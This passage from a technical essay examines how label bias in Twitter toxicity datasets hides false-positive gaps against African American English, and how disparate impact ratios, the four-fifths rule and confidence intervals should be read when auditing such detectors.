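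Medical imaging has a similar problem. *False Confidence* (2026) audits software that outlines the neck vertebrae in MRI scans. Experts made some of the dataset's reference labels, and a model trained on those labels made the rest. A new model trained on the same expert labels produced outlines closer to the machine-made labels than to the expert ones. Scoring it against the machine-made labels overstated its performance by about 8 points on a standard measure of overlap and could reverse the conclusion about whether it was fair.

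F1 could fall below F0 if the detector learned from different labels or if its developers corrected it for dialect. An auditor should therefore check where a detector's training labels came from before calling its reported FPR a minimum.

### How little mislabelling it takes

Nobody knows *a* for the Twitter datasets, but an auditor can calculate what different values would imply. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova did this for tools that predict reoffending in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). Those tools are tested against rearrest records, which mislabel people who reoffend but are never arrested as non-reoffenders, just as toxicity datasets mislabel some harmless posts as toxic.

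Their bounds require a guess at how many cases are mislabelled, but no assumption about which ones. In moderation, if a detector flags x of n posts labelled non-toxic, and another k harmless posts are labelled toxic, the true FPR lies between x/(n + k), if the detector flagged none of the k posts, and (x + k)/(n + k), if it flagged them all. In the 600-post example, the range is 2.5% to 92.5%.

The range is much narrower for a detector that flags nearly everything labelled toxic. In the tests by Halevy and colleagues, BERT had a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.002 on the AAE tweets in DWMW17. The test set has about 489 AAE tweets labelled toxic, so BERT left about one of them unflagged. Whichever of the 489 are really harmless, BERT flagged all or all but one of them. Adding these to the 4 flags on 13 labelled negatives gives the following:

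| Harmless tweets among the 489 labelled toxic | a | True FPR for AAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 5 (1%) | 28% | 44% to 50% |
| 13 (2.7%) | 50% | 62% to 65% |
| 49 (10%) | 79% | 84% to 85% |
| 122 (25%) | 90% | 93% |

If annotators were wrong about just one in 37 of the AAE tweets they marked toxic, BERT's true FPR is twice the reported one. (The ranges leave out sampling error.)

The same rate of mistakes has a much smaller effect on the FPR for Standard American English (SAE), which has about 400 tweets labelled non-toxic and 1,600 labelled toxic. If 2.7% of those 1,600 were harmless, BERT's FPR for SAE would rise from 11% to at most about 20%. Because AAE has so few tweets labelled non-toxic, annotators can hide a large FPR gap between the dialects even if they make mistakes at the same rate in both.

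### Evidence that annotators mislabel AAE

Sap and colleagues measured how closely the labels in the Twitter datasets follow dialect. A tweet's estimated probability of being AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in DWMW17 and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in FDCL18. Its correlation with the hate speech label in DWMW17 was close to zero (−0.06), so the link is with language that annotators found rude.

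These correlations alone don't prove that the labels are wrong. The keyword search behind DWMW17 favoured AAE tweets with swear words, and some of those tweets may really be offensive. A better test keeps the tweets the same and changes what annotators know about them.

Sap and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They drew 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, covering both dialects and all the labels, and divided the workers into three groups. The control group saw only the tweet. The second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the author's race. The third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Each group gave five annotations per tweet, rating whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The possible answers were "no" (0), "maybe" (0.5) and "yes"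 (1).

When workers were asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, the average answer was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in both the group given dialect information and the group given race information. The share of "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with dialect information and to 30.1% with race information. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, race information lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.25, but dialect information made no significant difference.

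The experiment shows that many annotators judge an AAE tweet more harshly when nothing tells them it is AAE. But it can't supply a value for a, because "could be offensive to anyone" is a looser test than the definitions the crowdworkers for DWMW17 and FDCL18 received. The control group's answers correlated only moderately with the original labels (0.59 for DWMW17 and 0.33 for FDCL18). Three quarters of the workers were white. Some may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced once the task mentioned race, so part of the drop may not reflect a better understanding of the tweets.

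Annotators' ratings also vary with their own views. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 AAE posts from FDCL18. Conservative annotators, and those who put more weight on tradition, rated the AAE posts as more offensive. The effects were small but statistically significant.

Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem of biased labels. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, and 18 of them rated AAE texts as more toxic than SAE ones. The average difference was small, at 0.09, compared with 0.77 for how professional the text sounded. Still, an auditor who uses a model to label the test posts may get labels biased in the same direction as the detector's errors.

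### Why reading the detector's errors does not find them

Halevy and colleagues read all 17 AAE test tweets that their ensemble, the system with a second classifier for AAE, had misclassified in one training run. "Misclassified" here means that the prediction differed from the label. They judged six of the 17 labels to be wrong:

| Type of error | Tweets | What Halevy and colleagues concluded |
|---|---|---|
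| Labelled toxic, not flagged | 10 | 5 harmless, 3 toxic, 2 unclear |
| Labelled non-toxic, flagged | 7 | 6 harmless, 1 toxic |

One of the five harmless tweets labelled toxic reads "yall trash but cold". Another is about living in the ghetto and eating cottage cheese three times a day. The tweet wrongly labelled non-toxic is a string of insults that mocks someone's mental health.

This is direct evidence of mislabelling, but the judges had designed the ensemble, and every label they rejected turned one of its errors into a success. They conclude that the usual scores probably understate how well bias-reduction methods work. That is true of these five tweets, because the ensemble was scored as wrong for correctly not flagging them as toxic.

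A hidden false positive is a tweet that the detector and the annotators both wrongly call toxic, so it cannot appear in a list of their disagreements. The number of errors analysed matches the pooled "Toxic" test set, where the ensemble flagged all but ten of about 594 AAE tweets labelled toxic. Any hidden false positives are among the roughly 584 tweets it flagged, which the error analysis did not cover.

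Correcting only the labels in the error list would make the FPR look better. Before correction, the ensemble flagged 7 of 26 labelled negatives, or 27%. Removing the insulting tweet leaves 6 of 25. Adding the five harmless tweets that the ensemble did not flag gives 6 of 30, or 20%. The FPR falls because the only harmless posts mislabelled as toxic that appear in the list are those the detector did not flag. An auditor who wants to estimate a must also relabel a random sample of the posts that were labelled toxic and flagged.

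The insulting tweet also breaks the assumption behind the formula, because it is a toxic post labeled non-toxic. Such errors make the reported FPR too high, since the auditor counts a justified flag as a false positive. Here, one tweet in 26 raises the FPR by three percentage points. The formula still works if F0 is recalculated without such posts.

### Is a higher false negative rate good news?

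A detector that no longer reproduces the annotators' errors will leave more harmless AAE posts unflagged. If those posts are labeled toxic, its reported FNR rises. Halevy and colleagues treat the highest FNR for AAE as the best, at least among the models that classify well overall, because a rise may mean a model is unlearning the bias.

The trouble is that a rise can also mean the detector is missing more abuse. Let m be the share of posts labelled toxic that are really harmless. Then:

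reported FNR = m × (1 − F1) + (1 − m) × true FNR

The first term grows when the detector stops flagging harmless posts, and the second grows when it misses toxic ones. The reported FNR doesn't separate the two.

In the pooled data, the ensemble's FNR for AAE was 0.016, compared with 0.008 for BERT, or about ten unflagged tweets instead of five. By the researchers' reading, half of the ten were harmless, but three were toxic, and two of those attacked Black people. The general classifier in the ensemble had flagged both attacks, but the AAE classifier then let them through, and a rule that rewards a higher FNR would treat those errors as improvements.

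Requiring good overall accuracy doesn't remove this risk. Halevy and colleagues also tested the models on hate speech alone, a label that few tweets carry. The ensemble missed 79.5% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful and BERT missed 52.4%, but their overall accuracy was almost the same (94.2% and 94.3%). Halevy and colleagues describe the ensemble's result as bias in favour of AAE.

Rereading the posts that one detector flags and the other does not would settle the question. The test set is so small that the gap between BERT and the ensemble in the pooled data is only a handful of tweets. A few people who know the dialect and have not seen the predictions could judge them in minutes.

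### What theory says about equal error rates

Most comparisons of false positive rates (FPRs) are based on equality of opportunity, which requires equal true FPRs, but an auditor can check only the reported ones. In *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper from Facebook, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) note that researchers often admit their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Whether equal reported FPRs reflect equal true FPRs depends mostly on which harmless posts annotators mislabel as toxic.

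If annotators mislabelled posts at random, the 60 of 600 harmless posts in the example that kept their non-toxic label would be a random tenth. A detector that flags 25% of them would also flag about 25% of the other 540, so F1 would equal F0 and the reported FPR would be correct. A high rate of label bias therefore doesn't make the FPR misleading by itself.

Two theoretical papers that make this assumption reach favourable conclusions about equality of opportunity. Both discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where the favourable label is "qualified". In moderation, the favourable label is "non-toxic", so their true positive rate corresponds to one minus the FPR used here.

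Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that a biased process randomly changes favourable labels to unfavourable ones, only in the disadvantaged group. They prove that the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data can be the best possible classifier on the true data. This requires that the two groups have the same base rate, that even the best classifier is wrong equally often in both, and that the disadvantaged group is not too large. If that group makes up at most a quarter of the data, the result holds as long as the best classifier's error rate is below one third. Equalised odds, a stricter criterion that also requires equal FNRs, doesn't recover the best classifier.

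Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) find the same difference in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. In moderation terms, if a detector is built to have equal FPRs across dialects on randomly mislabelled data, its FPRs are also equal on the true data, but FNRs equalised in the same way do not stay equal. The equal FPRs can still be high, because the biased labels make the decision rule stricter for both groups. The detector would therefore flag more harmless posts in both dialects.

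In the Twitter data, particular words and constructions mislead annotators and the detector learns the same cues, so random mislabelling describes the data poorly. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) also define label bias as depending only on a case's true label and group, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification for the sake of the mathematics.

At the other extreme, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, derive the same formula for the true FPR but replace F1 with the detector's flag rate on all posts labelled toxic. They argue that a detector trained only on biased labels has no other information about the truth, so it is as likely to flag a mislabelled harmless post as any other post labelled toxic.

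It follows that equal error rates on the labels can hide a large gap:

gap in true FPR = (flag rate on posts labelled toxic − reported FPR) × (difference in a between the dialects)

Suppose a detector flags 95% of the posts labelled toxic and 10% of those labelled non-toxic in both dialects. If annotators mislabelled half of the harmless AAE posts and 5% of the harmless SAE posts, the true FPRs are 52.5% and 14.3%, a gap of 38 percentage points, even though the reported FPRs are both 10%. The true gap would be larger for a detector that matched the labels more closely.

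On new posts, this result fits a detector whose flags depend on the same wording that misled the annotators. It doesn't fit the random mislabelling that Wang and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper, which makes F1 equal to F0. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. On DWMW17, BERT flags nearly 100% of the AAE tweets labelled toxic, so F1 must be high if more than a few of those tweets are harmless.

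The bounds of Fogliato and colleagues don't require choosing between the two assumptions. The researchers applied these bounds to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and asked what would follow if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants appeared to. For most ways of distributing the hidden offences, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the reported ones. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) similarly examines how strong a bias in the data would have to be to change the result of a fairness evaluation.

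Recent experiments indicate that better labels matter more than additional data from the disadvantaged group, which is often the first remedy people suggest. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. They removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's cases, or changed up to all of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing cases caused less discrimination than earlier literature had suggested. Biased labels were more harmful, especially when combined with proxies, which are features that reveal which group a case belongs to. Tweets are full of proxies because the spelling and grammar of AAE are visible in the text. Auditors of toxicity detectors seldom have the clean test data that these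 experiments used.

### If toxicity has no true label

All of this assumes that a post is in fact harmless or toxic, whatever annotators say. One can object that toxicity is a judgement, and that people judge differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the related point that settling labels by majority vote assumes a single truth. If there is no such truth, a "true FPR" seems to have no meaning.

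The objection is partly right, and *Annotators with Attitudes* supports it. Sap and colleagues ask whose perspective a detector should follow, and the annotators' race does not settle the question. In a separate test with 641 people and 15 posts, they expected white annotators to find AAE posts more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Replacing white annotators with Black ones would therefore not necessarily change the labels.

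Even if toxicity has no universal true label, the formula can use a standard such as a platform's written policy, applied by people who understand the dialect. Then a is the share of harmless posts, judged by that standard, that the original annotators marked toxic. A different standard gives a different a and a different FPR, and an auditor can report the results under each. The reported FPR also depends on a standard, the majority opinion of a few crowdworkers, so abandoning the idea of a true label would not make it a better measure.

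The objection confuses two questions that Bakalar and colleagues separate: whether a rule is fair, which is a matter of policy, and whether labellers apply it correctly to every group, which is a matter of fact. People can reasonably disagree about whether a platform should allow a reclaimed slur. But a labeller who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" as an insult is making a mistake under any policy, because they have misunderstood the sentence.

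Comparisons between annotators reveal some of these misunderstandings. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a study of software that detects emotions in tweets, compared three African American annotators who speak AAE with nine annotators who don't. The non-speakers' labels and the software's predictions both depended more on profanity and similar features of AAE than the speakers' labels did. This pattern makes F1 high because non-speakers and software misread the same tweets. When AAE speakers alone set the labels for tweets with many AAE features, one popular model wrongly detected anger in 60% of them, compared with 25% for general American English. Dorn and colleagues call the speakers' labels "silver" instead of "gold" because three people can't speak for a whole community.

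A stricter standard of toxicity also changes the result only modestly. Suppose a stricter judge considers 300 of the 540 disputed posts toxic. That leaves 300 of the original 600 posts as harmless, 240 of them mislabelled as toxic. The detector left only ten of the 540 unflagged, so it flagged at least 230 of the 240. Its FPR by the stricter standard is between 82% and 85%, while the reported figure is still 25%.

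## Comparing how often each dialect is flagged

A false positive rate (FPR) depends on annotators, because they decide which posts count as non-toxic. Halevy and colleagues therefore also compared how often a detector flags posts in African American English (AAE) and in Standard American English (SAE), regardless of how the posts were labeled. This comparison uses every post, and it shows a wide gap on DWMW17, where the FPR is largely inconclusive. But the detectors were trained on the same annotators' labels, so the gap mostly reflects the one in those labels.

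### Two ratios that need no labels

A disparate impact ratio divides one dialect's rate of a prediction by the other's. There are two versions:

favourable ratio = share of AAE posts not flagged / share of SAE posts not flagged

unfavourable ratio = share of AAE posts flagged / share of SAE posts flagged

Both ratios equal 1 when the detector flags the two dialects equally often. If it flags AAE more often, the favourable ratio falls below 1 and the unfavourable ratio rises above 1. To compute them, an auditor needs only the prediction and dialect for each post. In the 100-post example from the first section, the auditor would use only the totals in the bottom row, 51 flagged and 49 not flagged.

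Halevy and colleagues report both versions because they regard it as a matter of opinion which prediction is the favourable one. The two together also reveal the flag rates behind them. Call the favourable ratio F, the unfavourable ratio U and the SAE flag rate s. The flagged share of AAE posts is U × s and the unflagged share is F × (1 − s). These two shares must add up to 1, which gives:

s = (1 − F) / (U − F)

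The AAE flag rate is then U × s. (If both ratios are exactly 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, because equal flag rates of any size produce the same ratios.)

### Statistical parity, not predictive parity

Halevy and colleagues call their measure a "predictive parity ratio", which can lead a reader to the wrong formula. Predictive parity usually means equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged posts that annotators labelled toxic. Wiśniewski and Biecek (2021) define it that way in *fairmodels*, which describes software that checks models for bias. Equal flag rates are called statistical parity, group parity or independence. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* that a disparate impact ratio of 1 is the same as statistical parity.

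Predictive parity and statistical parity can lead to opposite conclusions. Annotators had labelled as toxic about 99% of the AAE tweets and 97% of the SAE tweets that BERT flagged in DWMW17, so by predictive parity the detector is slightly more reliable on AAE. But it flags AAE tweets far more often, so it treats AAE far worse by statistical parity. Predictive parity compares precision, which depends on the labels, so it has the weakness that Halevy and colleagues wanted to avoid.

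### What the ratios show on DWMW17

On DWMW17, BERT has a favourable ratio of 0.098 and an unfavourable ratio of 1.231. The SAE flag rate is therefore 0.902/1.133, or 79.6%, and the AAE flag rate is 1.231 times that, or 98.0%. About one AAE tweet in 50 goes unflagged, compared with one SAE tweet in five.

The FPR barely affects these figures, as the flag-rate formula in the first section shows. Annotators labelled 97.5% of the AAE test tweets toxic, and BERT's false negative rate (FNR) on them is 0.002, so flags on these tweets alone give an AAE flag rate of 0.975 × 0.998, or 97.3%. Flags on the remaining tweets add 0.025 × FPR, at most 2.5 percentage points.

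The unfavourable ratio would rise only from 1.22 to 1.25 over that range. The favourable ratio would fall from 0.13 to 0.01, a large relative change, but even 0.13 is far from equal treatment.

### How the labels return through training

Calculating these ratios doesn't require labels, but BERT was trained on them. Annotators labelled 98% of AAE tweets and 80% of SAE tweets toxic, and BERT flags 98.0% and 79.6%. Its ratios are almost identical to those of a detector that copied every label in DWMW17, which would have a favourable ratio of 0.02/0.20, or 0.10, and an unfavourable ratio of 0.98/0.80, or 1.23.

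The imaginary detector that copies the annotators' labels would also have an FPR of zero and a precision of 100% in both dialects. It would therefore pass tests of equal FPRs and predictive parity, but fail the favourable ratio by a wide margin. Wiśniewski and Biecek note that, apart from a few special cases, no model can satisfy both statistical parity and equal error rates. Here the conflict exists before anyone trains a detector, because the annotators labelled different shares of AAE and SAE text as toxic.

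The same pattern appears in the other datasets. The next table compares the ratios in the labels with those of N-Gram. "Hate" is a second pooled dataset, in which only tweets labelled hateful, racist or sexist count as positive. The label ratios are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Dataset | Favourable, labels | Favourable, N-Gram | Unfavourable, labels | Unfavourable, N-Gram |
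|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17 | 0.10 | 0.112 | 1.2 | 1.203 |
| FDCL18 | 0.22 | 0.194 | 3.2 | 3.398 |
| Pooled "Toxic" | 0.09 | 0.059 | 2.6 | 2.904 |
| Pooled "Hate" | 0.99 | 0.990 | 1.1 | 1.316 |

A low favourable ratio on such data therefore cannot show whether annotators mislabelled harmless AAE tweets or whether the AAE tweets in the sample really are toxic more often.

The labels also limit what a better detector can achieve. To reach a favourable ratio of 0.8 without changing its treatment of SAE, BERT would have to leave about 82 of the 502 AAE test tweets unflagged. Annotators labelled only 13 of the 502 non-toxic, so at least 69 of the unflagged tweets would be labelled toxic, and the auditor would count each as a false negative.

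Comparing a detector's ratio with the ratio in its labels is still useful, because it shows whether the detector adds to the disparity. Besse and colleagues made this comparison with census data in which women were 0.36 times as likely as men to earn over $50,000 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.39). A logistic regression trained on the data predicted a high income for women 0.25 times as often as for men (0.21 to 0.30), so it widened the gap. A random forest's ratio was 0.32 (0.27 to 0.37). Besse and colleagues count it as widening the gap too, but its interval overlaps the one for the data.

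N-Gram also seems to add to the disparity already in the labels. Its unfavourable ratios on FDCL18 and the pooled "Toxic" data are higher than those in the labels, mostly because it misses 15% to 19% of the SAE tweets labelled toxic but only 1% to 4% of the AAE ones.

### The benchmark and the ensemble

Halevy and colleagues calculated these ratios for eight classifiers on four datasets: DWMW17, FDCL18 and the two pooled sets. Like the error rates, each ratio is an average over ten random seeds.

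Three of the eight models are logistic regressions that represent a tweet in different ways: N-Gram, TF-IDF (which gives rare words more weight) and GloVe (which turns words into lists of numbers learned from a large body of text). The fourth is BERT, and the other four are attempts to make BERT fairer. Two of these use explanation regularisation, which estimates how much a phrase contributes to a prediction by hiding it from the model, then penalises the model during training for relying too much on certain phrases. Halevy and colleagues hoped this would teach the model to read the n-word and "ass" in context. The seventh, MinDiff, penalises a model when its scores for the two dialects are distributed differently, to bring their FPRs closer together.

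The eighth is the researchers' own ensemble, which works in steps:

1. A general BERT classifier judges the tweet. If it does not flag the tweet, the tweet stays unflagged.
2. If it does, the dialect estimator of Blodgett and colleagues calculates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. Below 60%, the flag stands.
3. At 60% or more, a second classifier judges the tweet again, and its decision is final.

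To build the second classifier, Halevy and colleagues first trained BERT to predict hidden words in the unlabelled AAE tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected, then trained it to detect toxicity using only the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets. They expected that a model trained on the dialect, like an annotator who knows a tweet is in AAE, would be less likely to mistake the dialect's ordinary features for abuse.

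The next table compares the ensemble with BERT. For FDCL18, the BERT figures are those of a version with explanation regularisation.

| Dataset | Favourable, BERT | Favourable, ensemble | Unfavourable, BERT | Unfavourable, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 1.231 | 1.223 |
| FDCL18 | 0.166 | 0.180 | 3.315 | 3.243 |
| Pooled "Toxic" | 0.058 | 0.072 | 2.850 | 2.778 |
| Pooled "Hate" | 0.987 | 1.030 | 1.231 | 0.445 |

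On the first three datasets, the ensemble moves every ratio slightly closer to parity. On DWMW17, it lowers the AAE flag rate from 98.0% to 97.7%, a difference of one or two of the 502 test tweets. On the pooled "Toxic" data, the rate falls from 96.2% to 95.3%, or five or six tweets. On "Hate", the ensemble overcorrects and flags AAE tweets less than half as often as SAE tweets.

Part of the improvement comes from the ensemble flagging slightly more SAE tweets than BERT does, which also brings the ratios closer to 1. The ensemble flags 79.9% of SAE tweets on DWMW17, compared with 79.6% for BERT, and 34.3% on the pooled "Toxic" data, compared with 33.7%. This increase accounts for about half of the change in the unfavourable ratio on DWMW17 and more than half on the pooled data. The second classifier never sees tweets that the estimator assigns to SAE, so the increase presumably comes from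 chance differences in training the general classifier.

The design also makes it easy to improve the scores, because the second classifier can remove flags from AAE tweets but never add them. If it removed one flag in 50 at random, BERT's favourable ratio on DWMW17 would rise from 0.098 to about 0.20, and its unfavourable ratio would fall to about 1.21. Both changes are larger than the ensemble's. The expected FPR for AAE would fall slightly and the FNR would rise, which Halevy and colleagues also read as a good sign. Overall accuracy would drop by less than half a percentage point. These scores therefore cannot show whether the second classifier interprets AAE correctly, and finding out requires reading the tweets it clears.

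Halevy and colleagues also point out that the ensemble performs almost as well as BERT overall. On the pooled "Toxic" data, its F1 score is 0.887, against 0.890 for BERT. (F1 combines precision with the share of toxic posts caught, and runs from 0 to 1.) But AAE makes up less than 5% of that test set, so even a sharp decline on AAE would barely change the score.

### When a broken detector looks fair

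On FDCL18, MinDiff's favourable ratio averages 0.616, more than three times the ensemble's 0.180. Its FPR for AAE is also lower, at 0.082 against the ensemble's 0.183, but its F1 score is only 0.429, compared with 0.896 for the ensemble.

The standard deviations, 0.406 for the ratio and 0.453 for F1, explain the contrast. They are large relative to the averages and are consistent with the model flagging nothing in five of the ten training runs and working reasonably well in the other five. Flagging nothing gives a favourable ratio of exactly 1, an FPR of 0 and an F1 of 0. The other five runs would have an F1 of about 0.86 and a favourable ratio of about 0.23, so the average ratio of 0.616 describes neither kind of run. When MinDiff worked, it treated the dialects nearly as unevenly as the other detectors did.

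On the pooled "Hate" data, MinDiff's favourable ratio is 0.400 and its unfavourable ratio is 0.600. At face value, AAE tweets are less likely to escape a flag and also less likely to receive one, which is impossible for a single detector. The figures fit four runs that flagged nothing and six that flagged everything. In both cases the detector treats the dialects identically, but one of the two ratios is zero divided by zero, and the averages seem to count it as 0. (The accuracy printed beside them, 93% in every run, fits only the four runs without flags, so it may come from a separate calculation.)

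A ratio of 1 means that a model treats the dialects equally, but it may treat them equally badly. Halevy and colleagues guard against this by comparing fairness only among the models that classify best, and they conclude that MinDiff performs poorly. An auditor should do the same, and should look at each training run before averaging.

### The range from 0.8 to 1.2

Halevy and colleagues treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as acceptable, a range they take from a 2006 handbook on employment testing. The lower limit is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants,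 the ratio is 0.70, which is below the limit.

The hiring rule needs no upper limit because it always divides by the highest rate, so its ratio never exceeds 1. A ratio that always has the AAE rate as its numerator can exceed 1, so it needs an upper limit. Wiśniewski and Biecek use 1/0.8, or 1.25, so that swapping the groups does not change the result. With Halevy and colleagues' limit of 1.2, swapping them can change it. On DWMW17, BERT's unfavourable ratio of 1.231 is outside Halevy and colleagues' range, but dividing the SAE rate by the AAE rate gives 0.812, which is inside it. Both ratios are within Wiśniewski and Biecek's limits.

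### The rule's federal standing

The US government has been withdrawing support for the legal theory behind the rule, disparate impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. Executive Order 14281 aimed to end the theory's use as far as possible, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department published a rule that effectively ended this liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes, as CBS News reported in *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

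Employment falls under a different part of the act, Title VII. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. In its view, unequal effects should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The same opinion describes the Guidelines as still in effect.

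Other agencies followed. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management issued a rule removing references to the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations, which has limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but such an agenda announces intentions and does not change the law, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The National Law Review noted that the commission had not yet issued a final rule. The commission said its rescission would not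 affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

At the end of 2026, the government is dismantling the guidelines behind this rule of thumb, but disparate impact remains part of Title VII because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Crowell & Moring point out that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable.

### Objections to borrowing the rule

None of these changes affects content moderation directly, because the Guidelines concern only hiring, promotion and similar decisions about workers. The figure of 0.8 is not based on the harm that a wrongly flagged post causes, so neither its adoption in 1978 nor its withdrawal now is a reason to accept or reject a toxicity detector.

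Even in employment law, the ratio does not decide a case. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, stress that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Under Title VII, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. A ratio helps only with the first step. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise researchers for treating this one part of the law as the whole.

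The later steps have useful counterparts in moderation. An auditor who finds an uneven flag rate can ask what the flags achieve, and whether another detector would catch as much abuse while flagging AAE less. Answering those questions requires evidence about which posts are toxic, and the ratio was attractive because it can be calculated without that evidence.

Raghavan and Kim also call the rule a crude test that flags some acceptable practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. They see further problems when developers use such a test as a target while building a model, because developers can game it. This would be easy with BERT on DWMW17. Flagging about 350 more SAE tweets would leave only 2.5% of SAE tweets unflagged and raise BERT's favourable ratio to 0.8, with its unfavourable ratio close to 1. Most of the newly flagged tweets would be ones that annotators had labelled non-toxic,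 and no AAE author would be better off. Besse and colleagues make a similar point about reaching statistical parity by changing the outcomes of arbitrary people.

### The verdict depends on which outcome is compared

A detector can pass on one ratio and fail on the other. The table gives four cases, with flag rates calculated from the ratios.

| Detector and dataset | AAE flag rate | SAE flag rate | Favourable ratio | Unfavourable ratio |
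|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DWMW17 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 0.098 | 1.231 |
| TF-IDF, DWMW17 | 98.9% | 89.0% | 0.100 | 1.111 |
| N-Gram, DWMW17, 80% dialect cut-off | 100% | 84.2% | 0.000 | 1.187 |
| BERT, pooled "Hate" | about 7% | about 5% | 0.987 | 1.231 |

TF-IDF fails badly on the favourable ratio but passes comfortably on the unfavourable one. BERT shows the reverse on the "Hate" data. N-Gram flags every AAE tweet in its test set, yet its unfavourable ratio is still between 0.8 and 1.2.

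The unfavourable ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the SAE flag rate, because a flag rate cannot exceed 100%. If a detector flags more than 83.3% of SAE posts, the ratio stays below 1.2 however many AAE posts it flags. For BERT on DWMW17, the maximum is 1.256, so its ratio of 1.231 is close to the worst possible score even though it looks like a mild disparity.

The ratio for a common outcome stays near 1, while the ratio for a rare outcome can take extreme values. Most tweets in DWMW17 are flagged, so the favourable ratio is the more sensitive one. On an ordinary platform, most posts stay up. If a filter flagged 4% of AAE posts and 1% of SAE posts, the favourable ratio would be 0.97, although AAE posts would be four times as likely to be flagged.

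In the table, BERT has the same unfavourable ratio, 1.231, on DWMW17, where the gap is 18 percentage points, and on "Hate", where it is one or two points. An auditor should therefore publish both flag rates and the difference between them, since a reader can calculate either ratio from the rates. If a policy requires a single ratio, the auditor should choose which outcome it compares before seeing the results.

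### Intervals for the ratios

A ratio should also be reported with a confidence interval. Besse and colleagues derived one for large samples and applied it to a German credit dataset. The ratio comparing applicants by origin was 0.77, just below four-fifths, but its 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could plausibly have been above or below four-fifths.

A common alternative works on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios near zero because the interval cannot become negative. If x₁ of n₁ AAE posts and x₂ of n₂ SAE posts have the outcome, an auditor multiplies and divides the ratio by:

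exp( 1.96 × √( 1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂ ) )

On DWMW17, BERT leaves about 10 of the 502 AAE tweets and 401 of roughly 1,968 SAE tweets unflagged. The favourable ratio is 0.098, and dividing and multiplying it by a factor of 1.86 gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.18. The unfavourable ratio uses the flagged tweets, 492 AAE and 1,567 SAE. Its factor is only 1.026, which gives an interval of 1.20 to 1.26.

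The favourable ratio is much less precise but supports a firmer conclusion, because even the upper end of its interval, 0.18, is far below 0.8. The unfavourable ratio is precise, but its interval starts at 1.2 and includes 1.25, so the data are not enough to determine whether BERT passes under either upper limit.

The favourable ratio is imprecise because, on this dataset, it varies with the same few tweets as the FPR. Although it divides by all 502 AAE tweets, only 10 of them are unflagged, and about nine of those are among the 13 that annotators labelled non-toxic. The ensemble's improvement from 0.098 to 0.114 is small compared with the ratio's interval. As with the FPR, the plus-or-minus figure beside BERT's ratio (0.014) reflects only the variation between training runs.

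The formula fails when a count is zero. At the 80% dialect cut-off, N-Gram flagged all 74 AAE tweets, so x₁, the number left unflagged, is 0. The Wilson interval for the unflagged share extends to 4.9%. N-Gram left 15.8% of SAE tweets unflagged, so the favourable ratio could be as high as 0.31 but is unlikely to be much higher. The ratio provides information here that the FPR cannot, because these tweets include no labelled negatives.

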